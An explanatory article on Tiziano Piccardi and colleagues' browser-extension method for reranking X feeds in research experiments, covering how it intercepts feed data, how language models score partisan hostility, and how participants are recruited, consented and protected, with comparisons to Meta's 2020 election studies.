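# Tiziano Piccardi's browser-extension method for feed-ranking experiments without the platform

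## Why run feed experiments without the platform?

Tiziano Piccardi and five coauthors developed a way to reorder posts on a social media site without the site's help. Volunteers install a browser extension. When they open X (formerly Twitter), the extension intercepts the incoming posts and, before the browser displays them, reorders them by a rule the researchers chose. The researchers randomly assign volunteers to different rules, then compare the groups' survey answers and behaviour to estimate how the order of posts affects people.

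Piccardi, a computer scientist, was at Stanford University when the work began and is now at Johns Hopkins. Martin Saveski of the University of Washington and Chenyan Jia of Northeastern University contributed equally with him. The other members of the team are Jeff Hancock, Jeanne Tsai and Michael Bernstein of Stanford. In June 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues released *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide to the method for other researchers, with accompanying code. That year they also used the method in a ten-day experiment with 1,256 people on X, and published the results in the journal Science as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). They revised the guide in February 2026, adding passages on ethics, the method's limitations and mobile phones.

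### What published ranking code leaves out

A feed is the ordered stream of posts that a social media site shows a user. X has a chronological feed of posts from accounts the user follows and a "For You" feed that an algorithm selects. The algorithm chooses from an inventory, which is all the posts it could show that user, including posts by strangers. In the design that Twitter published in 2023, a coarse retrieval system first searches a large number of posts for ones that might suit the user, and a more refined model then scores and orders those. Since people tend to interact with only a small fraction of their feed, mostly near the top, the order determines much of what they read.

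Reranking means changing the order of posts in a feed after the platform has chosen them. A browser extension can do this because users give it permission to alter the pages they visit, as they do with ad blockers.

The 2023 release gave outsiders the logic of Twitter's ranking but no way to reproduce it. Piccardi and colleagues point out that the order of a feed depends on machine-learning models that score each post, and that Twitter did not release the trained models. It also kept the inventory of posts closed, so outsiders cannot tell which posts the algorithm passed over. Even a complete working copy of the system would only predict which posts a person sees, while social scientists want to know how those posts affect the person's mood or politics. To learn that, they have to compare people whose feeds differ only by chance, because people who see a lot of hostile political content may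 well have gone looking for it.

### Older ways to experiment on feeds

Researchers can build an imitation of a social media site and stock it with posts. They then control everything and can show every participant the same material, which makes small effects easier to detect. Piccardi and colleagues acknowledge this advantage but doubt how well the findings apply to real platforms. The interface is unfamiliar, the posts may not resemble those participants normally read, and the usual social signals are missing. Participants may also behave differently simply because they know they are using a researcher's website.

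Other researchers pay people to stay off a site for a time and compare them with people who keep using it as usual. The setting is real, but the treatment removes friends' news, advertisements, quarrels with strangers and the feed's ranking all at once. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) criticizes such studies for producing broad averages that engineers and regulators cannot directly act on. For example, a regulator who learns that a month without Facebook changed little still does not know whether a different ranking would have changed anything.

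An experiment inside the company's own systems avoids both faults, since engineers can change only one component of the ranking for a random set of users. Andrew Guess, a political scientist at Princeton, told the university's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023) that he had joined the largest project of this kind so far because he had long considered such experiments "the holy grail for research on social media and politics".

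### The 2020 Facebook and Instagram studies

That project began when researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, approached Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University about studying the 2020 US election. Stroud and Tucker picked 15 more academics, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, which also notes that Meta was closely involved in the research questions and the design. Meta did not pay the outside researchers, and its *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) says they had full operational and intellectual independence.

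The first experiments ran for three months with consenting users. The researchers gave some people a chronological feed instead of the algorithmic one, removed reshared posts for others, and showed a third group fewer posts from like-minded sources. These changes had large effects on what people saw and how much they used the sites, but they "did not notably affect political attitudes", according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics.

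Later papers from the project reported similar results. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026) found that removing political ads for six weeks from the feeds of a random subset of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users had no detectable effect on polarization. In *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of removing posts by repeat publishers of misinformation from people's feeds. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney, writes in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) that the posts were removed for half of nearly 16,000 users. Exposure in those feeds fell by about 70%, but none of the ten outcomes changed on either platform.

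In September 2024 a dispute broke out over what the first experiments had measured. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed to 63 temporary "break-glass" changes that Meta had made to the Facebook feed to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election. The chronological-feed experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, so the algorithmic feed that served as its control changed partway through.

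Guess and his coauthors reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues used a different Facebook dataset and estimated that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by around 24% in a period overlapping with the experiment. They concluded that Facebook's emergency measures might account for a considerable part of the algorithm's apparent advantage.

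Their estimate is rough because the two periods do not match exactly and the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently. It also concerns exposure to untrustworthy sources, so it does not overturn the null result on polarization, but it does narrow what that result shows. The experiment found that people's attitudes were about the same under a chronological feed as under an algorithm that Meta was, for part of the experiment, deliberately adjusting to reduce untrustworthy content. It cannot show how a chronological feed compares with Facebook's usual algorithm.

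Science published the criticism alongside an editorial, Thorp and Vinson's *Context matters in social media* (2024). Meta told H. Holden Thorp, the journal's editor-in-chief, that it had been forthcoming about the emergency measures, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Guess and his coauthors replied that they had always compared the chronological feed with the algorithm in use at the time, that their paper had allowed that a different algorithm might produce a different result, and that their broader conclusions stood. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin professor who observed the project as its independent rapporteur, told Thorp that Facebook had publicly announced the changes but that the researchers had not discussed them widely.

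Meta's measures had an obvious public purpose, but the public still does not know the exact timing and effect of most of them. A company that changes its algorithm in the middle of a study does not have to register the change anywhere, which is a problem even if the company acts in good faith.

### The argument for independence

The case that Piccardi and colleagues make for working without the platform is spread over the guide and the Science paper. Put in order, it runs roughly like this:

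1. To find out what feed ranking does to people, someone has to vary the ranking of real feeds at random.
2. Platforms can do this on their own servers, but they rarely cooperate with outsiders, and when they do, they choose the partners and what may be tested.
3. Platforms keep changing, so a finding can become obsolete unless researchers are able to repeat the experiment.
4. Anyone who reads a feed on the web reads it in a browser, and there a consenting user can let researchers change it.
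5. Researchers can therefore run experiments on real feeds, and repeat them, without the platform's permission.

The 2020 project is the best evidence for the second premise because its safeguards were unusually strong. Wagner called the arrangement "independence by permission" and warned against making it the model for later work. In University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?* he recounts that Meta's researchers expected the feed experiments to show no big effects and pushed to have those papers finished first. Heiss and Freiling (2026) argue more generally in *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* that a platform that decides which data to share, and how to define the concepts behind them, has shaped a study before the academics begin their analysis, and that preregistering the hypotheses does not undo this.

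The misinformation study illustrates the third premise. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues relied on fact-checkers' verdicts to decide which sources to remove, but Meta ended third-party fact-checking in the United States in April 2025, before their paper came out in July 2026. UTS quotes them as saying the intervention "is no longer possible" in the United States.

This premise also counts against extension studies, since a result from X in 2024 will go out of date just as quickly. But researchers who don't depend on the platform can run the study again. Independence also gives some protection if the platform changes its algorithm during an experiment. In a reranking study on X, the new algorithm would supply the posts for both the control group and the reranked group, whereas Meta's emergency measures changed the algorithmic side of the comparison but not the chronological side. The fourth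 premise needs the most qualification, because a browser receives only the posts that the platform has already selected from its inventory.

Some critics of the platforms would rather change the law. Heiss and Freiling look to the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to give vetted researchers access to internal data. But they report that many platforms have interpreted the criteria narrowly and rejected or delayed applications without clear reasons. Bagchi and colleagues also want platforms to disclose major changes to their algorithms. Better access would help with the closed models and the hidden inventory, but it would not by itself let anyone outside the company show two groups of people different feeds, so the extension would still be useful.

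Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker argued for the method in a commentary that Science published alongside the experiment in November 2025. Tucker's support carries some weight because he had led the 2020 Meta project with Stroud. In their opening paragraph, reproduced in *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, they observe that testing a platform's features in the real world generally requires the platform's collaboration, "which rarely happens", and that even when it does, later changes may invalidate the findings. They expect no single study to settle the matter because Facebook may differ from TikTok, and X may have little in common with the Twitter of four years earlier, according to a passage quoted in Scimex's *Tweaking the feed on X can change our political polarisation*. They want researchers to build methods "that adapt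 to the current moment", and they consider Piccardi's viable.

### Earlier experiments with browser extensions

Piccardi and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write, in the abstract of their Science paper, that platforms today "hold the sole power" to study the effects of feed ranking. In 2022 a group of economists had already used a browser extension to change what people saw on three large platforms, also because the method suits settings where a platform's collaboration is hard to get.

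For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues recruited 742 people, mostly through advertisements on Twitter. For two weeks their extension only recorded what the participants saw and did. For the next six weeks it also hid toxic posts, comments and replies on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from 391 randomly chosen participants. A language model estimated the fraction of human raters who would call each text toxic, and the extension hid any text with an estimate above 0.3.

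That came to 7% of the material, and it made what the treated group saw 73% less toxic on average. These participants spent about 9% less time on Facebook than they otherwise would have. The toxicity of their own posts and comments fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. The first draft of the paper dates from December 2022, a year and a half before the guide.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues list other predecessors. Researchers had used extensions mainly to record what people encounter online, but also to change their settings, show them information or nudges, alter search results and hide advertisements. Farronato, Fradkin and Karr (2024) introduced *Webmunk*, a general-purpose, open-source extension that logs the pages, clicks and scrolling of consenting users and can modify web pages differently for different participants. Its makers have since replaced it with a second version,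 which they describe as cheaper and easier to use.

The revised guide cites neither the toxicity experiment nor Webmunk, so readers have to make the comparison themselves. The guide's contribution was to treat the feed as a ranking, since changing a live feed from the browser was already possible before 2024. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues removed posts, which Piccardi and colleagues class as an extreme form of down-ranking. The guide covers milder and more varied changes that a platform might adopt, such as moving a post down a hundred places, moving another up, or inserting one that the algorithm had not selected. Its code edits the feed data before the page displays them, while the economists' extension edited a page that had already loaded. The guide also explains how to place short survey questions among the posts and how to keep participants in a large study from dropping out during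 installation.

Other researchers have adopted the method's types of intervention, even outside live feeds. *The Ranking Effect* (2025), a study of how a Reddit post's rank affects the attention people pay to it, applied up-ranking, down-ranking and content editing to screenshots.

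## How does the extension intercept and reorder an X feed?

When someone opens X in a browser, the page loads without any posts. A script then requests them from X's server, which returns a batch of about 35 items, including ads, in a structured text format called JSON. The page's code turns this data into visible posts and requests more batches as the user scrolls. An extension can therefore edit the posts once they are on the page, or edit the data before the page displays it.

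### Editing the data before the page draws them

A browser represents an open page as a tree of elements, the Document Object Model (DOM), and an extension can delete, move or rewrite any part of that tree. Piccardi and colleagues consider editing the DOM the most straightforward method because the content is already in its final form and the element to change is easy to find. It suits an experiment that only hides posts, such as the economists' study of toxic content.

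To change the feed itself, Piccardi and his colleagues recommend editing the server's reply before X's own code draws the posts, so the user never sees the original order. This also lets researchers rearrange entries in a structured list instead of pieces of finished HTML. The page reports the user's actions to X through the same channel, so the extension can log likes and reposts without monitoring each button separately.

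To edit the server's reply, researchers have to work out how X's page and server communicate, and X can change that without warning. They could instead alter the data that the page's software framework holds in memory, but that code would depend on the details of the framework. The 2024 extension changed the ranking by editing the server's reply and used the DOM only to add its own elements, such as survey questions and a banner that told participants when the study was over.

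### How the injected script holds a reply

XMLHttpRequest is a browser's built-in tool for exchanging data with a server without reloading the page. A page's code calls its "open" function to set the address and its "send" function to make the request. The code also supplies a callback, a function the browser runs when the reply arrives. The whole method depends on a script being able to override "open" and "send" with its own versions, which JavaScript allows.

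An extension's ordinary scripts, called content scripts, cannot do it directly. They run separately from the page's code, so an override there would not affect the page's requests. Piccardi and colleagues therefore package the override as a separate file, which the content script inserts into the page as soon as the page loads. One feed load then runs like this:

1. X's page calls "open". The replacement version records the address and other details of the request.
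2. The page calls "send". If the address is the one that supplies feed posts, the replacement version substitutes its own callback for the page's. Other requests go through as usual.
3. X's server replies. The substitute callback holds the reply, so the page does not draw anything yet, and passes the raw data to the content script.
4. The extension reorders the posts itself or sends them to the researchers' backend, which returns an edited version.
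5. The injected script puts the edited data in place of the original and lets the page's code continue.

The page then displays the feed as if X's server had sent the posts in that order. The user sees X's usual loading circle while waiting. The injected script can also imitate the requests that scrolling would trigger, which gives the researchers a larger pool of posts to rerank.

Reordering posts on the participant's own computer is better for privacy, but large language models need a backend, so posts leave the computer and may pass to outside companies. The 2024 experiment used a backend, and its extension worked only on the "For You" feed. Participants could still read the chronological feed, but a tooltip regularly reminded them to switch back.

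Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used the same approach on X, Facebook and Reddit in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. Their extension captured the first 30 to 50 items that each platform served and sent them to a server that could reorder, delete or add posts.

### Finding the political posts

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the Science paper, describes the backend in detail. The backend first extracted the text of each post, skipping ads and account recommendations. It then added the title and description from the preview of any linked article, and the text of any quoted post. Because the models processed only text, they would probably have missed a hostile picture with a harmless caption.

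Scoring every post with a commercial language model would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers trained a smaller model, RoBERTa, to pick out the political posts first. They collected 50,000 posts in July 2023 from the reconstructed chronological feeds of 300 users across the political spectrum. GPT-4 labelled each post as political or not, using a broad Pew Research Center definition that covers officials, activists, social issues, news and current events. They trained RoBERTa on 45,000 of the labelled posts and kept the other 5,000 for testing.

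They also paid people to label 300 of the test posts, with three people labeling each post. Against the majority labels, the filter had an F1 score of 91.3%, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that are political) with recall (the share of political posts that are flagged). Recall was 90.5%, so the filter missed roughly one political post in ten, and those posts would never have reached the scoring stage. The filter may have performed somewhat differently in the experiment, because it had to sort "For You" feeds in the summer of 2024 but was trained on posts from chronological feeds a year earlier.

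### What counts as AAPA

The backend then scored the political posts for antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity, or AAPA. The researchers took the concept from a large study by Voelkel and colleagues, who had tested 25 ways of reducing such attitudes. It has eight factors:

- partisan animosity: dislike of people who support the other party
- support for undemocratic practices: willingness to give up democratic principles for partisan gain
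- support for partisan violence: willingness to use violent tactics against the other side
- support for undemocratic candidates: willingness to ignore democratic practices to elect one's own party's candidates
- opposition to bipartisan cooperation
- social distrust: distrust of people in general
- social distance: reluctance to have personal contact with supporters of the other party
- biased evaluation of politicized facts: scepticism toward facts that favour the other party's view of the world

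The researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a definition of each factor and asked whether a post expressed that factor, yes or no. A post's score is the number of yes answers, from zero to eight, and posts scoring four or more are classified as AAPA. To support this procedure, Piccardi and colleagues cite earlier work by team members, in which a language model agreed with trained annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

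Partisan animosity, social distrust, social distance and biased evaluation of facts tended to appear in the same posts. A post could reach the threshold of four factors with those alone, without endorsing violence or any undemocratic practice, so the AAPA category includes a good deal of everyday partisan hostility as well as open attacks on democracy. On average, 30.6% of the political posts in participants' feeds before the intervention qualified as AAPA.

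Both models were chosen in 2024, and even then GPT-3.5 Turbo was a compromise between speed and accuracy. Other teams have used different models for the same step. Stray and colleagues used GPT-4o to find posts that challenge political stereotypes. They used Google's Perspective API, a set of text classifiers, to score qualities such as compassion and curiosity.

### A worked example of down-ranking

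The 2024 backend split political posts into chunks of at most ten and, in each request, asked GPT-3.5 about one of eight factors for a whole chunk. If the filter found twelve political posts in the first batch when a participant opened X, they would make two chunks, and asking about all eight factors would take 16 requests. Asking about each factor for each post separately would take 96. The backend sent the requests in parallel, so the wait depended on the slowest request rather than their total. It also stored the scores, because popular posts appear in many people's feeds.

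Now suppose that the post in position 3 shows five of the factors. It counts as AAPA, and the backend calculates how far to push it down:

offset = position × score × 10 = 3 × 5 × 10 = 150

The backend removes the post from the batch, caches it and reinserts it when the participant scrolls to its new position in the same session. A political post with a score of three stays in its original position.

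With an offset of 150, a reader has to scroll through four or five more batches to reach the post. The median participant viewed 94 posts in a whole day, so most people would never get that far. The post stays in the feed, though, so a determined reader can find it. Piccardi and colleagues see this as an advantage for studying ideas that platforms might adopt, because some people who object to removing posts may accept ranking them lower.

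The researchers chose the formula so that posts with higher scores would take more effort to reach. It does this for posts that start in the same place, but it also multiplies by position, which can matter more than the score. As stated, the formula would move a post with the maximum score of eight down only 80 places from the top of the feed, while a post with a score of four in position 30 would fall by 1,200. A fixed offset, such as the guide's example of 100 places, would remove the effect of position, but it would move mild and extreme posts down by the same amount.

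### Why up-ranking is harder

Researchers can push a post down using only the batch of posts that X has already sent. Moving suitable posts up is harder because the batch may contain few or none, and researchers can't access the rest of X's inventory. If X chose the batch because its posts were likely to attract clicks and replies, reranking can only rearrange posts of that kind.

Piccardi and colleagues suggest several ways around this. The extension can move up posts that the page has loaded but not yet displayed, or imitate scrolling to collect more. It can also insert posts from elsewhere:

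- Researchers can write new posts, but then they have to reproduce working like, reply and share buttons, and a button that fails may give the experiment away.
- They can monitor accounts that tend to publish suitable material, but the necessary data access may be very expensive.
- They can transfer posts from other feeds, as long as they do not expose anything private and the posts still make sense in their new surroundings.

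In the 2024 experiment, for each person in the increased-exposure group, the backend looked for AAPA posts that X had recommended in the last 24 hours to other participants of the same political leaning and that the person had not yet seen. It took the 100 with the highest scores, picked one at random and inserted it at a random position. This happened about once every 30 posts during continuous scrolling.

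The time limit kept the posts topical, and the match on political leaning made them plausible recommendations. The two halves of the experiment were asymmetric, because down-ranking moved every AAPA post in a batch, while up-ranking added a single post from among the highest-scoring ones available. The term "up-ranking" is also imprecise, because X may never have selected the inserted post for that person.

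In one arm of their experiment, Stray and colleagues dealt with the missing inventory differently, by inserting posts from 95 news organizations, matched to each user's interests.

### Removing and rewriting posts

Researchers can use the same interception to remove a post. Piccardi and colleagues recommend recording what participants saw, because other content replaces every post that is moved down or removed, and that content may account for part of the effect.

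Researchers can also edit posts by changing the visible number of likes, replacing a picture, adding a warning about toxic language, or having a language model rewrite an aggressive post in a calmer tone. Rewriting could show whether people react to a post's topic or its phrasing. Unlike reranking, it also shows participants words the author never wrote.

### Keeping the delay short

This processing delays the feed, which could change how people behave. The political filter took 490 milliseconds on average, and each request to GPT-3.5 took a few seconds. Participants waited about 3 seconds longer than usual for their feed to appear.

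Participants normally noticed the wait at most once per session, because X loads later batches in the background while the user is still reading earlier ones, and the extension usually finishes scoring them before the user reaches them. Earlier research on websites, reviewed in the guide by Piccardi and colleagues, indicates that people tolerate waits of up to 2 seconds well, that their attitudes worsen noticeably after 4, and that at around 10 they often give up or turn to something else. A single 3-second delay falls between the first two thresholds.

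To limit delays, the backend stopped waiting for any GPT-3.5 request after 8 seconds and treated the factor in question as absent. A timeout could therefore lower a post's score but never raise it. Each request checked up to ten posts for one factor, so a single timeout could lower as many as ten scores by a point each. A post with exactly four factors would then score three and keep its place in the feed. In the reduced-exposure group, frequent timeouts would have weakened the treatment and made its effect harder to detect.

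The team's two accounts differ on how many people noticed the delay. In the guide, Piccardi and colleagues count 24 of the 1,256 participants (1.9%), but in the 2024 preprint they report that 2.8% mentioned a slowdown in the website's performance. They may have counted a wider range of complaints in the preprint, but they do not explain the difference. Both figures are low and probably underestimates, because the survey question in the preprint only asked openly whether the extension had affected people's experience in any way. Some participants may have noticed a short wait and not thought it worth mentioning.

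### Why the control group's posts go through the same process

The backend also scored the control group's posts, then returned the feed in its original order, so that both groups would wait the 3 extra seconds. If only the treated participants had waited, the researchers could not have told whether the delay or the order of posts had changed people's feelings. In the increased-exposure experiment, the backend also chose an AAPA post and a position for it in the control group's feed, but did not insert the post.

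In the reduced-exposure experiment, the backend chose a position for a possible in-feed survey question before it moved any posts. In both groups, it picked one AAPA post at random and marked the next position. A control participant might therefore read the hostile post and then the question, while a treated participant would find the question in the same part of the feed without the hostile post. In the increased-exposure experiment, the question came after the place where the extra post went or would have gone. Because the surveys appeared in different places, each experiment needed its own control group.

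This design isolates the effect of the ranking, but it cannot measure the effect of the software itself, because everyone in the study had the extension, the delay and the survey questions, and no one used X as they ordinarily would.

### The released code

The guide comes with code called *FeedMonitor*, which its makers describe as a "simplified blueprint". It runs in Chrome and Edge and follows the steps above. One file overrides XMLHttpRequest inside the page, another sends the posts to a server for reranking, a third handles the user's actions, and a fourth sets up the extension. The server is a small Python program that researchers can run on their own computers while developing a study. For a real experiment, the makers advise running it behind more robust web-server software.

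Other teams can use the code as a working example of interception, the part that takes the most knowledge of X's internal workings. They still have to decide which posts to move, how to recognize them and how far to move them. To repeat the 2024 experiment, they would also need a political classifier, a scoring service that can handle many requests at once, a cache for the demoted posts and a shared pool of posts for up-ranking.

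Scoring happens separately from interception, so a team could replace GPT-3.5 Turbo with a current model without changing the extension. But a different model may produce more or fewer yes answers to the same eight questions, so the team would have to recheck the threshold of four against human judgement.

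## How are participants recruited, informed and protected?

Piccardi and colleagues recruited participants for the 2024 experiment from 7 July to 14 August through Bovitz and CloudResearch, two services that supply researchers with paid study participants. They wanted adult X users in the United States who identified as Democrats or Republicans and could use Chrome or Edge on a desktop computer.

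### Screening

Candidates first accepted a consent form and installed an extension for a two-minute screening task, which paid $0.50. The extension opened X in a new window, automatically scrolled through the "For You" feed, collected about 180 posts and counted how many concerned politics or social issues. Only people whose feeds contained at least 5% political posts could continue, because reranking political posts does little to a feed that has almost none. Participants received $20 for finishing the study.

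| Stage | Bovitz | CloudResearch |
|---|---|---|
| Started the screening | 4,293 | 1,333 |
| Installed the extension and opened X | 1,753 | 1,036 |
| Supplied enough posts | 1,688 | 998 |
| Met the 5% threshold | 1,373 | 604 |
| Completed the first survey and enrolled | 1,155 | 508 |
| Completed the study (share of those enrolled) | 798 (69%) | 458 (90%) |

Bovitz lost about 60% of candidates before the extension collected any data, mainly because they were using phones or other unsupported devices, or unsupported browsers. CloudResearch, which let the team invite only desktop users and warn them that they would have to install software, lost about 20% at that stage. But the 5% threshold then excluded about 40% of the remaining CloudResearch candidates, compared with 19% of those from Bovitz.

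Some people missing from the last row dropped out. The team excluded others whose extension had recorded fewer than ten feed loads in ten days, and did not send them the final survey.

### Linking the extension to a participant

People who passed the screening took a 20-minute survey about their background, values, emotions and political attitudes. They then had to install the study's extension from the Chrome Web Store, which cannot pass a participant's ID to the extension. Without the ID, the researchers could not match someone's feed to their survey answers. The extension also needed the participant's party so that it could show Democrats questions about Republicans and vice versa.

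The team used a cookie, a small piece of data that a website stores in the browser, to pass each participant's ID and political leaning from the survey to the extension. If participants had typed in a code instead, some would have got it wrong, and in a large study the researchers would have spent a lot of time helping them. A link at the end of the survey contained both details and led to the team's server, which saved them in the cookie and displayed the installation instructions. Once installed, the extension opened a welcome page on the same server, where it could read the cookie and store the details permanently. A last link took the participant back to the recruitment service to mark the task as complete.

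If someone takes the survey in one browser and installs the extension in another, the extension cannot read the cookie, which stays in the first browser. Piccardi and colleagues therefore recommend emailing participants a link that contains the same details as the cookie, so that they can resume on the right computer.

### Ten days of use and removal

For the first three days, the extension left everyone's feed in its original order to give the researchers a baseline. It then reranked the treated groups' feeds for seven days. Each participant received an email at 6 p.m. local time reminding them to check X. To avoid tiring people, after someone answered an in-feed question, the system waited at least ten minutes before repeating that type of question and halved the chance of another survey that day.

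At the end, an email and a banner on X directed participants to a ten-minute final survey and asked them to remove the extension. According to the guide, the extension must stop collecting data and changing the feed when the study ends, unless the consent form allows otherwise. Because participants may forget to remove it, researchers should either guide them through uninstalling it or build it to switch itself off. An extension left installed could also interfere with the next study a participant joins.

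### What participants agree to

Piccardi and colleagues tell researchers in their guide to obtain approval from an institutional review board (IRB), the committee that reviews research on human participants in the United States, or an equivalent body. Participants should see the consent form as early as possible and sign it before the extension collects any data. If they refuse, the installation should stop. Participants should know the risks and be able to withdraw without penalty. The guide also recommends a plain summary of what the extension does and does not collect, with statements such as "we do not have access to your direct messages". After the study, researchers should explain its purpose and disclose any manipulation or deception.

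The 2024 experiment had IRB approval, and participants could leave at any time. However, they received the $20 only if they finished, which gave them a financial reason to stay.

Participants also received only essential information about the study's purpose, because people who know what researchers expect may answer accordingly. Chenyan Jia told Northeastern Global News, in *New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power*, that for a participant, "basically you can't notice anything in terms of the reranking". In the final survey, 74.2% of participants reported no effect on their experience of X. This subtlety helps the experiment but weakens the right to withdraw, because people cannot object to a change they haven't noticed. A full explanation afterwards is therefore more important. In the preprint, the team describes a closing message with a survey link and removal instructions,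 but does not mention a debriefing.

### What the system recorded and where it went

The extension recorded when posts came into view, the participant's likes, reposts and clicks on external links, and the time spent on the X tab. The backend stored these records, and the team kept participants' email addresses to send instructions and reminders. Piccardi and colleagues state that the records covered only actions on the main feed and included no private content.

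That limit depended on how the team wrote the code. A script running inside X's page could in principle also read direct messages when a participant opened them. Participants had to trust the researchers not to collect more than they had promised.

The posts themselves also went to the backend. The guide notes that some scoring models can run in the browser, which would be more private. But the increased-exposure experiment needed a central server regardless of the model, because it copied posts from one person's feed to another's.

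The political filter also helped privacy by limiting what was sent to OpenAI, which runs GPT-3.5. Only about a third of the posts participants viewed in the first three days were political. The published request format also has no field for the participant's identity. But the filter did not hide names or personal details in the posts.

### What the team published

Piccardi and colleagues placed the public dataset in the Dryad research repository in December 2025. It contains survey answers, in-feed answers and counts of activity such as posts viewed and liked, but not the text of any posts. Participants had agreed to have their data published in de-identified form.

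The team replaced each participant's ID with a hash, a scrambled version that is hard to reverse. Someone with a list of Bovitz or CloudResearch IDs could hash them all the same way and look for matches, so the team added a secret string to each ID before hashing it.

The researchers also removed participants' ages, because Dryad allows at most three demographic attributes per person. The documentation still lists gender, race, education, income, perceived social standing and party, with no explanation of how Dryad counts these. Someone who knew that an acquaintance had taken part might be able to use these details to narrow down which row was theirs, and the same file records sensitive opinions, including support for partisan violence.

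### Showing people more hostile posts on purpose

In the increased-exposure experiment, the backend added an average of 10.9 AAPA posts a day to each treated participant's feed, although the median was about five. The researchers expected these posts to worsen feelings toward the other party, and they did, slightly. The posts also made participants angrier and sadder while scrolling.

In the preprint, Piccardi and colleagues argue that their work "does not introduce extra risks". They point out that the inserted posts already existed on X and that platforms already intervene in people's feeds.

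Neither point supports so strong a claim. A post can exist on X without reaching a particular person, and the experiment depended on some people seeing posts they would otherwise have missed. If the extra posts could do no harm, there would have been little reason to test them. *Public attitudes towards social media field experiments* (Straub, Burton and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the practice of judging a study's risk by what users would be exposed to anyway, because people experience risk on social media differently. X reranks feeds for its own purposes, which is a good reason to study the effects but does not make adding hostile posts harmless.

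A more modest defence is stronger. The participants had consented, the treatment lasted a week, and all of them already had some political content in their feeds. The team could no longer detect the changes in emotion in the final survey. The experiment also showed whether more hostile content makes people more hostile, which down-ranking alone could not. The risk therefore seems acceptable, though it was not zero. Participants still felt colder toward the other party in the final survey, and the team did not measure how long this lasted.

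In the revised guide, Piccardi and colleagues are more careful than in the preprint. They acknowledge that inserting posts may influence people's emotions and attitudes, and ask researchers to minimize harm and show that a study has clear scientific or social value.

In *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media experiments*, Straub and Burton (2025) suggest involving users in the design of such studies and agreeing in advance on when to stop. For example, researchers might pause a study if many participants report distress during initial testing. Piccardi's method suits such a rule because its in-feed surveys already measure anger and sadness during the experiment. Researchers would have to compare the treated group with the control group, since news can upset everyone at once. The 2024 experiment, for instance, coincided with an assassination attempt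 on Donald Trump and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race.

### The Facebook emotional contagion study

Jeff Hancock had already coauthored a feed experiment that caused an outcry over consent. In June 2014, he, Adam Kramer of Facebook and Jamie Guillory reported in PNAS that they had changed the emotional content of nearly 700,000 people's Facebook feeds to see whether emotions spread between users. People who saw fewer negative posts then used slightly more positive words and slightly fewer negative ones.

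The Facebook users did not know about the experiment. According to *Emotional Contagion*, part of the social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, critics objected mainly that participants had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms of service and that no third party had meaningfully reviewed the study's ethics. The journal, PNAS, responded with an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, which acknowledged questions about informed consent and the opportunity to opt out.

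Piccardi's team met both objections. Its participants signed a consent form before installing anything, and an IRB approved the procedures. As Straub and Burton note, review boards rightly do not treat acceptance of a platform's terms as consent to an experiment. The extension makes it hard to skip getting consent, because nobody's feed changes until they install it. Still, people in both studies could not easily tell how researchers had changed their feeds.

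### What users think of such experiments

Straub and colleagues surveyed 499 people in the United States who regularly used Facebook, X or Reddit. Most (84.8%) were at least slightly aware that academics sometimes use social media data. Fewer knew what researchers do to users: 66.3% thought academics had created fake accounts for experiments, 51.8% that they had sent users private messages, and 42.9% that they had posted publicly on users' profiles. *Author Correction* (2025) fixed a chart of these answers that had its bars swapped.

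The respondents also read descriptions of four real experiments and generally found them somewhat acceptable. Liberals rated them 0.37 points higher than conservatives did on a scale from −2 to 2, but the analysis was exploratory and included only 131 conservatives. The experiments involved replying to users in public, messaging them privately or encouraging them to follow certain content. None reranked a feed, so the ratings are weak evidence of how people would judge Piccardi's method.

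The answers about study design are more useful here. Of nine factors that might affect their concern about a study, respondents most often rated participants' awareness as extremely important (38.3%). Only 21.2% gave that rating to the type of data, 16.1% to the number of users studied and 11.2% to the length of data collection. The extension does well on awareness, at least for the people who install it.

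### The people who wrote the posts

Participants can consent only for themselves, but other people wrote most of the posts in their feeds. In 2024 the team analysed those posts, sent some to OpenAI, moved some down and copied others into strangers' feeds, all without the consent of the people who wrote them.

The consequences were probably slight for most authors, because a demoted post lost only a few readers among several hundred treated participants. Copying a post carries more risk, because it puts a real person's words in front of new readers who may reply with abuse.

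Many of these posts were public, but as *Social Data*, a review of the pitfalls of research with social media data, points out, public access alone does not make research ethical. Users seem fairly relaxed about academic use of their data. In a survey of 564 users by Williams, reported in *Attitudes Toward the Ethics of Research Using Social Media*, 37.2% were not at all concerned about university researchers using their information, 46.4% were slightly concerned, and 16.4% were quite or very concerned. But users who agree to let researchers read a post have not necessarily agreed to let them show it to someone else.

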